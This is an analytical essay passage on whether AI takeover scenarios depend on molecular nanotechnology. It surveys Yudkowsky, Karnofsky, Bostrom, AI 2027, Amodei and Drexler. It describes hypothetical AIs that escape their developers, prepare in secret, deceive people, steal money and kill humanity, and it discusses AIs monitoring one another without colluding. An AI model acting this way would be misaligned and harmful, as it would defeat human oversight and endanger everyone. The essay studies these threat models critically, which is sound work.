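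Critics answer that nobody can assess a route that nobody has described. If an unknown method can replace every refuted one, no evidence could ever count against the danger, and the same reasoning would justify fear of hidden aliens. The chess analogy is also incomplete, because people trust the program for having won many games under fixed rules, from a starting position with equal forces. Even a brilliant player cannot checkmate with a lone king. A superintelligence would likewise need something to work with, so it matters what computers, factories and human helpers it could reach.

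The critics also charged that the nanotechnology example made people believe a conclusion the rest of the argument had not established. One defender of the example in the thread came close to agreeing, and praised it for giving people "an obvious intuitive path to the apocalypse", which was useful against those who thought a computer would always need humans and so would never kill them. Someone replied that God or the Devil would do just as well. But Yudkowsky's phrase "diamondoid bacteria" convinced some readers that the whole subject was nonsense, and titotal noted that the critic Émile Torres had cited it as a reason to dismiss AI risk.

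In the thread, Yudkowsky recommended Drexler's *Nanosystems*, where he said the physics had already been done. He complained that leplen had called the idea unsupported and then, on hearing of the support, called it bad publicity instead. Leplen replied that the post had always been about publicity and that Drexler's work did not settle the matter. Another commenter, who had tried to make a career in molecular nanotechnology, agreed that Drexler had the physics right but thought Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build the technology went well beyond Drexler's. The commenter asked whether Drexler had ever suggested that the first protein machines would work without a lot of trial and error.

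Leaving nanotechnology out of the argument would also cause a problem if the technology turned out to be possible. One participant observed that people who had joined the cause expecting an AI to rig elections might oppose the precautions needed against one that could build replicators.

### Which claims need nanotechnology?

Nanotechnology supports three claims about a hostile superintelligence: it could defeat humanity, it could do so within days, and it could then survive without human workers.

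The first claim depends least on nanotechnology. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He estimated that whoever trained the first AI of roughly human ability could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If the copies worked together against people, they could earn or steal money, hire helpers, break into computer systems and set up somewhere people could not easily reach them. This also answers Yudkowsky's remark about the hostile human genius, since a hundred million of them acting together would be more dangerous than one. But the copies would have to cooperate and avoid being noticed until people could no longer stop them. Leplen likewise expected an AI to rely on manipulating humans, rigging elections and making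 friends.

Members of the Foresight Institute also came to think that computers were a more urgent problem than nanotechnology. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann put the most advanced stage of nanotechnology decades away. They argued that a world could not be safe from powerful AI until it was safe from ordinary cyberattacks, because an AI would be good at finding the same weaknesses. Their most pressing example was the American electricity grid. An attack on it could do up to a trillion dollars of damage, according to the insurance market Lloyd's, and leave several states without power for months.

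An AI that attacked people with existing technology would risk cutting off its own electricity. It could do damage quickly in many ways, but it would have no quick way to replace what it damaged. Self-copying nanotechnology would remove this problem, because the machines that defeated people could also build power supplies and computers.

The claim about speed is therefore much weaker without nanotechnology. Suppose an AI starts with the equivalent of ten thousand general-purpose robots and needs a billion to run an economy by itself. Its robot stock would have to grow 100,000-fold, which is about 16.6 doublings.

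| What is being copied | Time per doubling | Time to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Production systems at the speed proposed in *Nanosystems* | 10,000 seconds | 1.9 days |
| Nanofactories together with their power supply | 3 days | 50 days |
| Bus-sized factories that use some nanotechnology | 1 week | 4 months |
| Ordinary robots and the factories that make them | 1 year | 17 years |

The second row follows Phoenix and Treder, who speculated in their chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic that nanofactories and everything needed to support them might double in as little as a few days. The third comes from the LessWrong thread, where a commenter calculated that machines the size of a Greyhound bus, doubling every week, would cover the Earth's surface in 44 weeks, but admitted that the machines' waste heat would probably cook everything first. The one-year figure for robots is an assumption.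 A superintelligence might shorten it considerably by designing better robots, but it would still need mines, smelters and chip factories.

Machines powered by sunlight may take even longer than a few days to double. Phoenix and Treder cite an estimate that a simple nanofactory would use 200 kilowatt-hours of energy for each kilogram it made. A solar panel that converts 20% of sunlight into electricity averages about 40 watts per square metre over day and night, or roughly one kilowatt-hour a day. One square metre would take about 200 days to power the production of one kilogram. To double in two days, the system would need about 100 square metres of panel for every kilogram of its total weight. Even if the system were all panels, they could weigh only 10 grams per square metre, an eighth as much as office paper.

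An AI could still prepare in secret for years and then strike within a day, but slow preparation would give people more chances to discover the plan.

The third claim, that an AI could survive without human workers, depends on the AI having some kind of self-sufficient industry. Today's computers need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and thousands of companies contribute to making an advanced chip. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would probably stop running soon afterwards. Robots could eventually do all the work, so nanotechnology isn't necessary, but an AI that relied on robots would have to wait until there were enough of them.

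Until then it would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working. This is limited reassurance, because people might willingly maintain an AI that made them richer, and go on building robots for it until it no longer needed them. Someone in the thread pointed out that farmers kill corn's pests even though corn has no intelligence. An AI might also kill everyone without expecting to survive, either by mistake or because its goal did not require it to exist afterwards.

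If nanotechnology is impossible, people could still lose control to a hostile superintelligence, but it would be much less likely to replace them in a week. This would also weaken Yudkowsky's conclusion that the first powerful AI had to be Friendly because nobody would get a second chance. If an AI needed years of human help, some failed attempts might be visible and survivable, and a rival a few months behind might catch up.

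Nanotechnology could also increase the danger from AI before any AI used it. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) tried to add up the effects of atomically precise manufacturing, a newer name for Drexler's proposal, while warning that it might not be feasible. They counted its effect on AI as harmful because the technology could produce much more powerful computers. Yudkowsky had worried about the same thing in 2008.

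### Later versions of the story

Two years after his chapter appeared, Yudkowsky helped write a short account of AI risk that leaves out nanotechnology. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) imagines superintelligent AIs with access to data networks and autonomous robots. These AIs might take all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for their own purposes, and people would die because they need some of the same resources. The paper argues that AIs might improve very suddenly, but it doesn't estimate how long they would need to build the robots. In effect, it keeps the first and third claims and drops the second. Yudkowsky and his colleagues may have left out nanotechnology simply because they were writing a brief introduction for outsiders, so the omission doesn't show that he had lost confidence in it.

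Bostrom brought nanotechnology back in *Superintelligence* (2014), which introduced many academics and technology executives to AI risk. In his main takeover story, an AI improves itself, prepares in secret and then acts openly. He reprinted Yudkowsky's protein route as an illustration and noted that only the molecular design required more than human intelligence. The final attack might use self-copying biological or nanotechnological weapons. Alternatively, people might die without being attacked, as nanofactories covered the Earth with solar panels, reactors and other installations, perhaps within days or weeks.

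Bostrom also considered an AI that gained power by hijacking politics, manipulating markets or taking over existing weapons. He thought these methods might work but would be unnecessarily slow compared with machinery that operated at molecular speed. So for him too, nanotechnology mainly made the AI's victory faster. He still wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, for the reason he had given in 2002.

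In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky returned to the protein route with a scenario in which the first machines build diamond-like bacteria that live on sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. He said he chose nanotechnology as his example because it had been analysed in enough detail to show that it would be sufficient. The example illustrates his general claim that a powerful enough mind could easily "bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". This combines the first and third claims, and the synchronised attack adds speed. But the detail he relied on came mostly from theoretical designs, and in 2023 titotal found that experiments had confirmed very little of it.

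Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, tells a slower story. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional AI called Sable escapes from the company that built it. It steals money, recruits people and copies itself, but it still needs humans. It causes a disease that leaves society short of healthy workers and increasingly dependent on AI and robots. Only near the end does it develop the molecular machines that wipe out humanity. The book presents this as one possible story, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real superintelligence to do something stranger. They compare people today to the Aztecs, who could not have predicted guns from seeing Spanish ships.

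This plot needs much less chemistry early on than the 2008 route. The AI uses people first, then robots, and gets nanotechnology after it has largely won. If nanotechnology proved impossible, the AI could continue with robots. However, people have longer to find out what is happening, so the plot depends more on the AI's skill at deception.

Several reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objected to the AI's sudden gain in ability. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, complained that the book relied on an intelligence explosion without properly arguing for it. The philosopher William MacAskill also objected to the assumption of a sudden leap, since he expected people to learn from weaker AIs first. The blogger Scott Alexander shared much of Yudkowsky and Soares's concern but found the book's story of Sable unconvincing, partly because a single new technique makes the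 AI so much more capable. These objections would apply even if Drexler was right about nanotechnology.

Alexander had also worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In its darker ending, competing governments let superintelligent AIs build a robot economy in special industrial zones. In 2030, when the AIs no longer need people, they kill them with biological weapons. This is the third claim without nanotechnology, and the AIs need years and a great deal of government help. The story is only as plausible as its assumption that the governments would keep trusting the AIs for that long.

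In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, discussed similar dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He answered the objection that such geniuses would have no bodies by arguing that they could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up the development of robots, or work through people who never met them. He quoted Bill Joy's essay from 2000, but biology was the technology that worried him most. There he feared, as Joy had, that people would misuse technology, and he thought AI could supply the expertise they lacked.

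Amodei describes physical means that already exist or that many companies are trying to build, so readers can take him seriously without accepting the arguments in *Nanosystems*. They still have to believe that AIs could coordinate large projects in the physical world and that safeguards on biology would fail.

### What did Drexler think AI would do?

Drexler came to disagree with Yudkowsky more about AI than about molecular nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people could get superintelligent abilities from a large collection of separate AI services, each built to do a limited task. One might propose designs, another test them, and another write software, including software for better AI services. He thought AI research could speed up enormously this way without anyone building a single mind with plans of its own. These services resembled the automated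 engineers in *Engines of Creation*.

He also thought Bostrom's account of what a superintelligence could do ignored what everyone else could do. An AI that is extremely good at designing weapons has an overwhelming advantage only if its opponents are much worse at it. If governments and companies already had equally capable services and had used them to prepare defences, a single hostile AI might not be able to take over. This would undermine the first-mover effect even if nanotechnology worked exactly as Drexler hoped. But the argument assumes that the defenders prepare in time and that defence can keep up with attack. Yudkowsky had doubted the second assumption since the 1990s.

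If Drexler is right about AI, people would again face the war that Yudkowsky had expected in 2000, because services that do what their users ask could design nanoweapons for a government as readily as defences. In recent essays for his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, Drexler has argued that AI could also help with this danger by making it possible to design and build defensive systems quickly and to verify agreements between rivals. He still rejects the picture of AI as a creature with its own ambitions. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive because it selected for survival, whereas developers select AI systems for being useful. That is a good reason not to assume that every AI will want to survive, but an AI might still try to stay in operation because its task requires it, as in Yudkowsky's 2001 discussion of convergent subgoals.

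Drexler and Yudkowsky discussed a related question in 2022, after Drexler proposed using several superintelligent systems to check one another's work. Drexler thought people could prevent the systems from conspiring by training them differently, giving them different roles and limiting what they remembered. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than building one AI that thought only about nanotechnology. Unlike designing molecular machines, monitoring other AIs requires thinking about minds and deception, the subjects he least wanted a superintelligence to study. He suggested an alarm that would go off if the nanotechnology AI started thinking about minds at all, but he still expected the plan to fail.

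Yudkowsky wanted to use the nanomachines to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example in *AGI Ruin* was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI, though he considered this task needlessly difficult because the machines would have to search for the chips in the open. He had a simpler use in mind but declined to name it.

One reader objected that Yudkowsky was now relying on nanotechnology in a new way, because his rescue plan used an AI confined to nanotechnology and would work only if nanotechnology was possible and could do the job. The reader accepted nanotechnology as an example of what a hostile AI might do, since such an AI would probably think of something else just as good. Yudkowsky answered that "we basically know it's possible", because living cells already contain molecular machines and engineers could make much stronger ones, as aeroplanes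 are stronger than birds. Another reader replied that even a superintelligence could not skip the research, because the published experiments came from different laboratories with different equipment and left too many possibilities open. Yudkowsky's confined AI could not avoid this difficulty by trying something else, as a hostile AI could.
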